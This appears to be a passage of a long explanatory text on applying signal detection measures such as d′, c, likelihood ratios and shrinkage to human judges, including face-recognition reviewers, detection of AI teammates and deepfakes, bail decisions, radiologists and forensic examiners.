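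The researchers ran four commercial face-recognition algorithms on photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons in total. From each algorithm they took nine pairs of lookalikes that it would have wrongly matched, three from each of three ranges of strictness. They added three pairs that showed the same person. Each volunteer judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The condition here is "same person", and "not sure" counts as a no.

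| Algorithm's rate of false matches | Same-person pairs called "same" | Lookalikes called "same" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 67% | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 67% | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Stricter software confuses two strangers only when they look more alike, so the pairs it confuses are also harder for people to tell apart. Reviewers caught about 91% of these pairs in the first row and still caught 79% in the last, but the share they missed more than doubled.

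Edakoth and colleagues also conclude that reviewers used a less conservative criterion for the hardest lookalikes, because c fell from 0.46 to 0.18. This is probably a misreading. The pairs came in random order, so reviewers could not tell which range a pair belonged to and adjust their standard for it. All three rows also use the same 67% hit rate, taken from one set of same-person pairs, so only the curve for the lookalikes moved, closer to the curve for real matches. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, it should fall by half as much as d′ even if reviewers never changed their standard. This matches the results, in which c fell by 0.28 and d′ by 0.57.

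The algorithms differed as well, though they were about equally accurate on their own. In the strictest range, reviewers accepted about 17% of the lookalikes from algorithms A and D, 24% of those from B and 29% of those from C. The reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 with C to 1.44 with D. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms rely on much the same features as people do and so make mistakes that people find hard to spot. An agency that has people check its software's results should probably test the software and reviewers together before buying.

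The evidence that particular algorithms differ is weak, however. Each figure comes from about 200 reviewers but only three pairs of lookalikes, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the gap, and recruiting more reviewers wouldn't fix this. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to say "different".

Reviewers miss a larger share of the software's false matches at stricter settings, but fewer get through overall because the software makes far fewer. In a million comparisons between strangers, software set to a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 makes about 1,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table reviewers would let through nearly 90. At 1 in 100,000, it makes about 10, and reviewers would let through two or three.

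People also change their decisions about faces when the task stays the same. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of photographs three times in one session. In half the pairs, both photographs showed the same person.

| | Same-person pairs right | Different-person pairs right | All pairs right | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 85.0% | 78.7% | 81.8% | −0.13 |
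| Second time | 90.3% | 71.7% | 81.0% | −0.41 |
| Third time | 92.2% | 69.5% | 80.8% | −0.50 |

The area under the ROC curve didn't change, so people had become readier to say "same", not better or worse at telling which pairs matched. Someone who saw only the first column would think they had learned from practice, and someone who saw only the second would think they had grown tired or careless. When another 83 people did the task once a week for three weeks, c drifted in the same direction, but only from −0.12 to −0.27. The Norwegian radiologists drifted towards saying no during long batches, but cancers were rare in their work, whereas half of these pairs matched.

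Although total accuracy barely changed, people often changed their minds about particular pairs. In the single-session experiment, they gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the same-person pairs and 36% of the different-person pairs. Many of their mistakes were therefore temporary, and averaging one person's three ratings of each pair raised accuracy to 84.0%. Averaging ratings from three different people raised it to 88.5%. If a stranger's nose reminds someone of the other photograph, it may do so all three times, while another person might not notice it. Averaging reduced the drift towards "same" in the single session but didn't remove it.

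### AI-made content

Detecting deepfakes, which are realistic media made by AI, is the same kind of task as detecting lies. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 56 papers on how well people recognise them. The review pooled both accuracy and d′, using 137 results from 86,155 participants. Its main result was that people did about as well as chance, hence the preprint's title, *As good as chance*. The last search for papers was in October 2024, so every fake in the review is at least two years old, and the tools for making them have improved a great deal since.

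Yan, Jin and colleagues tested people in live conversation in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (May 2026). They put 786 people into online teams of three to solve a problem, discuss an ethical dilemma or write something creative. Some teams included one or two AI agents, which the researchers passed off as ordinary teammates. Afterwards, each person said whether each teammate was human or AI, or chose "not sure".

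| | Called "AI" | Called "human" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human teammates | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

People correctly identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, and mistook 27.6% of the human teammates for AI. Yan and colleagues give a d′ of 0.117, with a margin of error from −0.007 to 0.257, and conclude that people couldn't tell the difference. Leaving out the "not sure" answers gives a d′ of 0.12. The type of task made no clear difference.

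The false-alarm rate makes it very unlikely that people could recognise AI teammates and were just reluctant to accuse them, a possibility the 31.7% alone could not rule out. Yet the conversations contained plenty of clues, because a computer program could tell AI from human teammates with high accuracy using features of their messages. People relied on cues such as quick replies and a scripted tone, which had little to do with whether a teammate was an AI.

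"At chance" may slightly understate people's ability to tell the two apart, though. On a seven-point scale, they rated AI teammates as a little less human than the real humans, 5.10 against 5.40, a difference unlikely to be luck. They may have picked up a faint signal that was rarely strong enough for them to say "AI".

The study also shows how the choice of bias measure can change the conclusion. Yan and colleagues report bias as β, the likelihood ratio at the criterion, and describe its value of 1.065 as a slight tendency to answer "human". But the logarithm of β is c multiplied by d′, so when d′ is almost zero, β stays close to 1 wherever the criterion is. Calculated from the same two rates, c is 0.54, about three times as large as the bias of the people who judged lies. Counting "not sure" as a no accounts for part of this, but c is still 0.37 without those answers. People's reluctance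 to call a teammate a machine makes sense, since nobody had warned them that some of their teammates might be machines.

Yan and colleagues also calculate a d′ for each participant. The scores averaged about zero, which the researchers take to mean that the group result wasn't hiding a minority of good detectors. But each person judged only two teammates, so someone who was good at spotting AI would have the same score as someone who guessed right twice. People in all-human teams also had no AI teammates to detect.

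## How to score a judge when the right answer is uncertain or missing

Yan and colleagues knew which teammates were AI agents because they had put them in the teams. Measuring sensitivity and specificity always requires a reference standard, but few are as good as theirs. At work, people's judgements often have to be checked against another person's opinion, or against outcomes that are known for only some cases. Judges may also decline to answer, which leaves nothing to compare with the standard.

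### When the reference standard makes mistakes

Suppose a judge is never wrong, but the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of 1,000 cases, 100 have the condition.

| | Standard says yes | Standard says no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 90 | 10 |
| Judge says no | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 135 | 865 |

The standard misses 10 real cases and wrongly labels 45 others as positive. The judge gets all 55 right, but a researcher who trusts the standard will count them as the judge's mistakes. The judge's sensitivity then appears to be 67% (90 of 135) and specificity 98.8% (855 of 865). These rates give a d′ of 2.7 and a c of 0.92, so the perfect judge appears to make errors and to be biased towards saying no.

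The 67% is the standard's own positive predictive value, so it depends on the base rate. With the same judge and standard, it would be 95% if half the cases had the condition and 15% if 1% did.

A researcher who knows the standard's error rates can correct for them, as long as the judge and the standard make their mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, the judge's measured accuracy will be too high. A judge with the same error rates as this standard would score a sensitivity of 62% if their errors were independent, but 100% if both were wrong on exactly the same cases, which is higher than a perfect judge would score.

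Shared mistakes are likely when experts set the right answers for other experts. Radiologists train and test themselves on sets of mammograms. A biopsy can't always settle whether a radiologist should have recalled a woman, because some cancers don't show on the image and some harmless findings need a closer look. Test designers therefore ask experts to decide. Onega, Anderson and colleagues (2013) had three experts independently assess 314 examinations, 143 of them from women with cancer. Pairs of experts agreed on whether to recall the woman in an average of 74% of the cancer cases and 63% of the others. All three agreed on both recall and the position of the abnormality in only 55% of the cancer cases and 42% of the others.

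A radiologist scored against only one of these experts would often lose marks for disagreeing with an opinion that the other two didn't share. Onega and colleagues recommend using at least three independent experts and a consensus, especially for women without cancer.

A consensus can still be wrong. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes a study of palm prints in which researchers knew the true answers. In 45 cases, an examiner said two prints came from the same person when the consensus was that they didn't. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

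### When the judge's decision hides the outcome

In the United States, a judge deciding on bail has to consider whether a defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court or commit a crime. Nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, which researchers call selective labels. The judge doesn't fully control which outcomes are missing, since some defendants stay in jail only because they can't pay the amount the judge set.

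Suppose a judge jails 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of the 700 released fail to appear. If jailing someone counts as predicting that they would have failed to appear, the judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on how many of the 300 jailed defendants would have failed to appear, which nobody knows.

| Jailed defendants who would have failed to appear | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
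| 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 46% | 26% |
| 100% | 74% | 0% |

The court's records would be the same whether the judge did no better than a lottery at choosing whom to jail (second row) or was right in every decision to jail (last row).

One could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants who went free. But a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the records, such as the defendant's behaviour in court. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all methods for filling in such outcomes depend on assumptions that no one can verify.

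Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City, which compared judges with a computer program that predicted defendants' risk. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can have the program pick the 10 riskiest of them to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Both groups come from similar defendants, and the outcomes for everyone in them are known.

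Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison above because the program would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the figures depend on assumptions about what those people would have done.

Lenient judges' decisions can't show what defendants would have done if released when every judge would jail them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections assume every case has a reasonable chance of a known outcome, an assumption that fails when experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case.

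### Separating skill from preference in pneumonia diagnosis

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), the economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for American veterans' hospitals. The economists knew which patients each radiologist had diagnosed with pneumonia and which undiagnosed patients soon came back with it, but they didn't know which of the diagnoses were right.

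Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. Researchers had often assumed that doctors diagnose at different rates only because they weigh false alarms and missed cases differently, which in signal detection terms means they use different criteria. If that were the only difference, the radiologists who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer cases, so the radiologists must have differed in skill as well.

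The argument relies on radiologists getting similar patients, as they would if a hospital assigned X-rays to whoever was free.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 80 | 120 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 |
| Correct diagnoses, if 50 patients have pneumonia | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms, if 50 patients have pneumonia | 40 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
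| False-alarm rate | 4.2% | 9.5% |

The total of 50 is a guess, but A is better whatever the total is. If both groups contain the same number of cases and A missed 10 fewer, A must have found 10 more. Since B still diagnosed 40 more patients in all, B must have raised 50 more false alarms.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnostic decisions. They also inferred from their model that radiologists considered a miss worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones therefore sensibly diagnosed pneumonia on weaker evidence. A hospital that told all its radiologists to use the same threshold could leave patients of the less skilled ones worse off. The researchers found that improving skill would do more good than a uniform guideline.

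The count of missed cases is imperfect because some patients catch pneumonia after the X-ray, and others recover without treatment or go to a different hospital. Random assignment should spread these patients fairly evenly among the radiologists, so they affect the estimated rates more than the comparison between A and B.

### Warnings about things that never happened

Intelligence analysts are hard to score for a different reason. People remember misses, such as an attack nobody predicted, and false alarms, such as weapons that didn't exist, but nobody records the months when an analyst rightly raised no alarm. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, from a US National Research Council volume on intelligence analysis, McClelland (2011) proposes scoring analysts with d′ or the area under the ROC curve. Analysts would only need to attach a probability or a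 category to each prediction, and researchers would check the outcomes later.

At the time, the predictions were often too vague to score this way. American National Intelligence Estimates included a standard page defining words such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly". When McClelland searched the unclassified estimates from several years, those words were scarce. "Could" was much more frequent, and no outcome can disprove a prediction that something "could" happen.

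Scoring also requires a list of occasions on which an event might have happened but didn't. Suppose analysts cover 50 countries for a year and warn of ten coups. Six of those coups happen, as do four others they didn't warn of, so sensitivity is 60%. If the unit is one country for one year, there are 40 non-events, and the four false alarms give a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of 1.5. If the unit is one country for one month, and the six correct warnings named the right month, there are 590 non-events. The false-alarm rate then falls to 0.7% and d′ rises to 2.7, even though the analysts know no more about coups.

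Scoring a judge requires fixing the questions and time periods in advance and recording an answer to every question, including the dull ones. Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts can still be scored after more than 140 years because he made one for every region in every period, including the 2,680 times he correctly forecast no tornado. Intelligence warnings are harder to score than Finley's forecasts because a warning that leads the police to stop an attack can look like a false alarm.

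Without such a record, claims about bias are hard to check. McClelland suggests that well-publicised mistakes push people towards the opposite mistake. In 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* failed to treat an Iraqi fighter as hostile, and the fighter's missiles killed 37 sailors. The following year, in the same region, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A more lenient criterion for firing could plausibly explain the second mistake, but one miss and one false alarm by different crews can't establish that anyone's criterion changed.

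### Fingerprint examiners who don't reach a conclusion

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. The mark may be too smudged to use. If it is usable, the examiner can call the comparison an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin, Buscaglia and Roberts gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. They found hard non-matching pairs by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a successor study with 156 examiners and a newer FBI search system. The table leaves out marks that examiners considered unusable.

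| | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same finger** | | |
| Identification | 61% | 74% |
| Inconclusive | 31% | 21% |
| Exclusion (wrong) | 7.5% | 5% |
| **Different fingers** | | |
| Identification (wrong) | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Inconclusive | 11% | 16% |
| Exclusion | 89% | 84% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the 2011 figures also leave out marks that examiners thought were good enough only for an exclusion. Examiners in the newer study called about 16% of same-finger marks and 17% of different-finger marks unusable.

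Wrong identifications were very rare in both studies. If we count an identification as a yes and anything else as a no, the 2011 examiners had a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about 1.3, a stricter criterion than Finley's for tornadoes. Their profession considers a wrong identification much worse than a wrong exclusion. This caution led to wrong exclusions, which 85% of the examiners made at least once.

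The overall false-alarm rate is a poor guide to any one examiner's rate. The six wrong identifications in the 2011 study came from five people, and one participant made most of those in the newer study. Ulery and colleagues said that these errors were too rare to measure each examiner's rate precisely, since examiners saw an average of only 33 non-matching pairs each.

An examiner who rarely commits to an answer can also have a misleadingly low error rate. One examiner in the 2011 study made no wrong exclusions, but identified only 16% of the matching pairs and excluded only 5% of the usable non-matching ones. Ulery and colleagues point out that an examiner who often answers "inconclusive" also fails to serve justice.

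### Three error rates from one set of bullets

A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires, and firearms examiners compare these marks to decide whether the same gun fired two items. They call many more comparisons inconclusive than fingerprint examiners do, so their error rates depend heavily on how researchers count those answers.

Monson and colleagues, who work at the FBI Laboratory, tested 173 examiners, using guns and steel-jacketed bullets chosen to make the task difficult. The table shows the results for bullets, with three grades of "inconclusive" combined.

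| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

An inconclusive answer can count as right, count as wrong, or drop out of the calculation.

| How "inconclusive" counts | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| As right | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| As neither (left out) | 2.0% | 3.7% |
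| As wrong | 66% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues report the figures in the first row. They say they don't count inconclusives as correct and only decline to call them errors, but the figures are the same either way. Their main argument is that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer can't be false. Damage, corrosion and poor contact with the barrel can leave too few marks on a bullet, and an examiner who then says so is doing the job properly. Counting these answers together with wrong identifications would combine an admission of uncertainty with a mistake that could send an innocent person to prison. Policy also affects the answers, because 7% of the examiners worked for laboratories that don't allow eliminations based on fine marks.

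Critics reply that examiners can then avoid errors by answering "inconclusive" in hard cases. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that "inconclusive" is a mistake when the marks are good enough for a conclusion, and suggested that a panel of experts could decide when they are. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, give an example from a 2023 proficiency test by the commercial company Collaborative Testing Services. None of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One was easy to rule out. For the other three, examiners made false identifications 19% of the time and answered "inconclusive" 48% of the time. The company accepted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer. Leaving out the inconclusive answers would raise the error rate to 37%, and counting them as wrong would raise it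 to 68%.

Until about 1998, the company scored inconclusive test answers as errors, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022).

Experts can also be wrong about which inconclusives are justified. A panel could penalize an examiner for a correct elimination because it thought the marks were too poor to support one. The scoring rule matters little when few people decline to answer. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), Kukucka objected that a study of handwriting examiners included inconclusives in the denominator, but leaving them out raised the false-alarm rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered that the study didn't count inconclusives as correct either, because including them lowered the rates of correct answers.

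Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, propose publishing the whole table of results instead of arguing over two rates. They note that an examiner who always answers "inconclusive" would have an error rate of zero, the same as one who gets everything right. They would also ask separately whether an examiner followed the laboratory's procedure, which an inconclusive answer can break without being false.

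Reporting the full table is the best of the proposals, because anyone who has it can calculate whichever figure they need. A juror who hears that an examiner made an identification needs its likelihood ratio. From the bullet table, that is 1,076 out of 1,405 divided by 20 out of 2,842, or about 109. Leaving out the inconclusives would lower it to 47, because that removes far more of the different-gun comparisons than the same-gun ones. The 109 applies only to these guns and to the examiners as a group, and 80% of them made no errors with bullets. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) advise against summarising their results with overall rates, because they found such large differences between gun models and between examiners.

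Inconclusive answers are also evidence. In Monson and colleagues' data, examiners gave them for 20% of same-gun comparisons and 65% of different-gun comparisons, a likelihood ratio of 0.31. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found the same ratio for cartridge cases from one model of Beretta pistol. For a HiPoint model it was 0.018, so if the chances were even beforehand, an inconclusive answer would leave about a 2% chance that the cases came from the same gun. Guyll and colleagues argue that prosecutors should tell the defence about inconclusive results because they tend to favour the suspect.

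Signal detection theory can use all the answers without calling any inconclusive right or wrong. Scurich and Albright propose that examiners rate their confidence in every comparison. The three grades of "inconclusive" already work somewhat like confidence ratings, since they run from partial agreement between the marks to partial disagreement. Treating the bullet results as a five-point scale gives an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93. Examiners eliminated only 34% of different-gun comparisons, but they can evidently see more difference than that figure suggests. Much of the dispute is about how much difference they require before making an elimination.

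### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Sometimes there is no reference standard, only several people's opinions of the same cases. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates from such opinions. They illustrated it with anaesthetists' assessments of whether patients were fit for surgery.

Suppose judges A, B and C each say whether 1,000 images show a disease. The first four columns of the table give their answers.

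| A | B | C | Images | Chance of disease by majority vote | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 205 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 95 | 100% | 92% | 91% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 65 | 100% | 80% | 78% |
| Yes | No | No | 55 | 0% | 26% | 40% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55 | 100% | 67% | 42% |
| No | Yes | No | 85 | 0% | 15% | 12% |
| No | No | Yes | 135 | 0% | 6% | 4% |
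| No | No | No | 305 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The method needs a rough starting answer for each image, and a majority vote is good enough. Two or more judges said yes to 420 images, so those count as diseased for now, and every judge is scored against these labels. Judge A said yes to 365 of the 420, a sensitivity of 87%, and to 55 of the other 580, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

The next step is to reconsider every image using these rates. For the 55 images where A said no and B and C said yes, the odds of disease start at 420 to 580. A's no has a likelihood ratio of about 0.14, B's yes about 5.8 and C's yes about 3.3. Multiplying the starting odds by these three ratios gives odds of about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of disease, whereas the majority vote had treated these images as certainly diseased.

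Then score the judges again, counting each of those images as 67% of a diseased image and 33% of a healthy one. The new rates give new chances, which give new rates, and so on until the numbers stop changing.

| | Scored against majority vote | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sensitivity, false-alarm rate | 87%, 9% | 86%, 11% | 90%, 10% |
| B: sensitivity, false-alarm rate | 85%, 15% | 82%, 17% | 80%, 20% |
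| C: sensitivity, false-alarm rate | 77%, 23% | 72%, 27% | 70%, 30% |
| Images with disease | 42% | 42% | 40% |

The majority vote made B and C look better than they were, because their own votes helped decide which answers counted as right. By the end, A's opinion counts for almost as much as B's and C's together. When A says no and the others say yes, their answers nearly cancel out. The chance of disease then stays close to 40%, the rate across all images, so the disease is now more likely to be absent than present.

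The method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement between judges, so it depends on why they agree. Dawid and Skene assumed that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. For example, if an image shows disease, judge B must be no more likely to miss it when judge A has missed it. The judges must also be right more often than not, because the same answers would fit the model equally well if every yes meant no.

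### Why agreement is not accuracy

Breast screening in England is a good test of that assumption because two readers interpret each woman's mammogram separately. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed readings from 2012 to 2014 for 401,682 women. The two readers agreed about recall for 93.6% of the women attending for the first time and 97.2% of the others.

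These figures are less impressive than they look. At first screenings, one reader recalled 9.6% of women and the other 8.9%. If both had chosen women at random, they would still have agreed 83% of the time, nearly always because neither recalled her. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

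For first screenings, this is (0.936 − 0.833) ÷ (1 − 0.833), or 0.62.

Kappa can mislead too, because it corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how common recalls are. At first screenings, the readers agreed less often about women with cancer (89.8%) than about women without it (93.6%), but kappa was higher for the women with cancer (0.79 against 0.59). Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa isn't suitable for screening and recommend percentage agreement, PABAK or Gwet's agreement coefficient instead. But PABAK and Gwet's coefficient can be high even for poor readers. The readers scored 0.87 on PABAK and 0.92 on Gwet's coefficient, while two readers who recalled women at random at the same rates would score about 0.67 and 0.80.

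None of these statistics measures whether the readers were right. At first screenings, 1,279 women had cancer, counting cancers found up to the next screening. Neither reader recalled 461 of these women, and all 461 shared misses count as agreement.

The assumption of independent errors also fails badly here. The two readers missed 42% and 40% of the cancers, so if their errors had been independent, they would both have missed the same cancer in only about 217 cases. Some of the extra shared misses were probably cancers that no reader could have found, because they were too small to see or not yet there.

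Of the 767 women with cancer whom the second reader recalled, the first reader also recalled 687, or 90%. If the two readers missed cancers independently, that would be a fair estimate of the first reader's sensitivity. The first reader's actual sensitivity was 58%. The estimate was too high because the second reader's recalls left out the cancers that were hard for everyone.

The readers also shared false alarms. Both recalled 4,492 of the women without cancer, when independent errors would have produced about 608 such cases. Dawid and Skene's method would tend to treat these women as having the disease, because it assumes that readers make mistakes independently and both readers had recalled them. With a third reader of the same kind, it would probably sort the women by whether their mammograms looked suspicious, and rate the readers as accurate because they agreed with that sorting. Biopsies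 would still be needed to find out how many of the women with suspicious mammograms had cancer.

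## Whether rates measured in a person on one occasion hold on another

It would take years to find out how well one radiologist detects cancer, even with a biopsy for every suspicious mammogram, because few of the women she screens have cancer. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, examined three years of screening records for 83 American radiologists. Only 58 had read mammograms from at least 10 women with cancer, the minimum for calculating sensitivity, and those 58 had read mammograms from an average of 26 such women.

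People usually quote a radiologist's sensitivity to predict how she will do next year or on other images. How reliable that prediction is depends on how much of the figure is due to luck and how far skill and bias carry over from one setting to another.

### What 26 cancers can show

Suppose a radiologist caught 22 of 26 cancers, a sensitivity of 85%. Call her true sensitivity p, meaning the share she would catch over a very large number of similar cancers. Her results on batches of 26 would vary around p with a standard deviation of

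√(p × (1 − p) ÷ 26)

The 95% confidence interval contains every value of p for which a result of 85% is within 1.96 standard deviations of p. The lowest is about 66%, where the standard deviation is 9.3 percentage points, and the highest is about 94%, where it is 4.7 points. Her record is therefore consistent with missing one cancer in three or one in 16.

Her specificity is much more certain, because the radiologists had read an average of 3,554 mammograms from women without cancer. With that many, a specificity of 91% has a margin of error of one percentage point either way. But d′ and c depend on both rates, so they are no more certain than her sensitivity. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, the low end of the interval for her sensitivity gives a d′ of 1.8 and a c of 0.46, and the high end gives a d′ of 2.9 and a c of −0.10. Because c could be positive or negative, three years of work are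 not enough to tell whether she is reluctant to recall women.

Narrowing the margin for sensitivity to five points either way would require about 175 cancers. At her rate, that would take 20 years, and her skill would probably change in the meantime. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, most American clinics can't count the cancers they missed because they have no link to the registries that record them.

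### How much of the spread is luck

The radiologists' sensitivity at work averaged 87% and ranged from 65% to 100%. Chance alone could produce much of that range. If 58 radiologists each had a true sensitivity of 87% and 26 cancers to find, their measured sensitivities would have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. There would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them found every cancer, and a better than even chance that at least one found 18 or fewer (69%).

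So a group with no differences in skill would typically range from about 69% to 100%, nearly as wide as the real group's range. Some of the real radiologists had read only 10 cancers, which raises the standard deviation due to chance to 10.6 points for them. The range of sensitivities is therefore almost no evidence that these radiologists differed in skill. It isn't evidence that they were equal either, because this much chance variation could easily obscure true differences of about five points.

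Specificity ranged from 72% to 98%, with an average of 91%. Each radiologist in the study had at least 139 healthy women, and even with 139, chance would give a standard deviation of only 2.4 points. A specificity of 72% is nearly eight standard deviations below the average. Either the radiologists really differed in how often they recalled healthy women, or some of them had patients who were much harder to judge.

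### Pulling extreme scores towards the average

The hierarchical models mentioned earlier can also allow for luck. They combine each person's own record with the group average:

estimate = group average + w × (own rate − group average)

The weight w is the variance of people's true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from chance. It rises from near 0 for someone with a short record to near 1 for someone with a long one.

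If radiologists' true sensitivities average 87% with a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25. The variance from chance is about 1,131 (87 × 13) divided by the number of cancers.

| Radiologist | Cancers caught | Own rate | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.18 | 84% |
| B | 17 of 26 | 65% | 0.36 | 79% |
| C | 26 of 26 | 100% | 0.36 | 92% |
| D | 170 of 260 | 65% | 0.85 | 69% |

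B and D have the same rate, but only D has read enough cancers for anyone to be fairly sure she is below average. C's perfect record so far is mostly luck.

By these estimates, B should catch about 79% of her next batch of cancers and C about 92%, even if neither changes. So if a hospital sends its lowest scorers on a course, their scores will usually rise afterwards, whether or not the course helped.

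Models used in practice estimate the true variance from the data instead of assuming it, and usually calculate on a different scale. Backmann and colleagues used a model of this kind in the Norwegian study of long batches of mammograms. They treated each radiologist's level as a random effect, meaning a draw from a common distribution, so that a radiologist with few readings couldn't distort the results.

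If A really does catch only 70% of cancers, the adjustment will keep her estimate near average, and so too high, until she has missed many more. The estimate also depends on the choice of group, which is the reference-class problem again. If A is a trainee, it probably makes more sense to pull her estimate towards the average for trainees.

### Whether a test predicts performance at work

A radiologist reading a test set can see more cancers in an afternoon than in a year at work. Miglioretti and colleagues built five sets of about 110 mammograms each to find out whether radiologists' results on test sets match their performance at work. Three sets contained 15 cancers and two contained 30. Three experts had rated how hard each cancer was to see. In some sets a third of the cancers were subtle, and in the others 13% were.

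The researchers randomly assigned each of the 83 radiologists to one of the first four sets. About two years later, 48 of them took the fifth. They knew that cancers were more common in the test than in ordinary screening, but not how common. In the main comparison, the researchers judged test readings against the experts' opinion about which women to recall, and readings at work against whether the woman had cancer.

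Sensitivity averaged 69% on the tests and 87% at work, and specificity averaged 74% on the tests and 91% at work. These differences wouldn't matter if the radiologists ranked in the same order in both settings, so the researchers calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of people on two measures.

| Test sets | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.36) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |
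| Few cancers, and harder to see | 0.46 (0.16 to 0.69) | 0.24 (0.01 to 0.45) |
| More cancers | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.12) | 0.08 (−0.25 to 0.39) |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. Even the correlation of 0.46 leaves 79% of the variance in the radiologists' ranks unexplained, and the correlation of 0.24 leaves 94%. The correlations for sets with more cancers are compatible with no relation.

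Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that obvious cancers don't help to separate good readers from poor ones, because everyone finds them. They find it harder to explain why having fewer cancers should help. Chance may be part of the explanation, since 0.46 is the highest of 30 overlapping correlations in their main table. One of the sets with 30 cancers also had many subtle ones, and its correlation for sensitivity was −0.51. That set was read by only 15 radiologists, so the result is not good evidence that doing badly on the test is a sign of skill.

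The small number of cancers also limits how high the correlation for sensitivity can be. If only 36% of the variance in sensitivity at work reflects real differences, as in the example above, and half of the variance on the test does, the highest correlation we could expect is √(0.36 × 0.5), or about 0.42, even if true skill on the test matched true skill at work exactly. Both percentages are guesses, but the calculation shows that a low correlation for sensitivity is weak evidence about whether the test measures the right thing.

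Small samples don't explain the weak correlation for specificity. Each test set had roughly 60 to 80 mammograms that the experts would not have recalled, so chance would give a standard deviation of about five or six points, but the scores ranged from 30% to 97%. Specificity at work was measured even more precisely, from thousands of readings. Yet the overall correlation between specificity on the test and at work was only 0.14. Radiologists who recalled many healthy women at work often did not do so on the test, perhaps because they changed their criterion by different amounts or because the women at some clinics were harder to judge.

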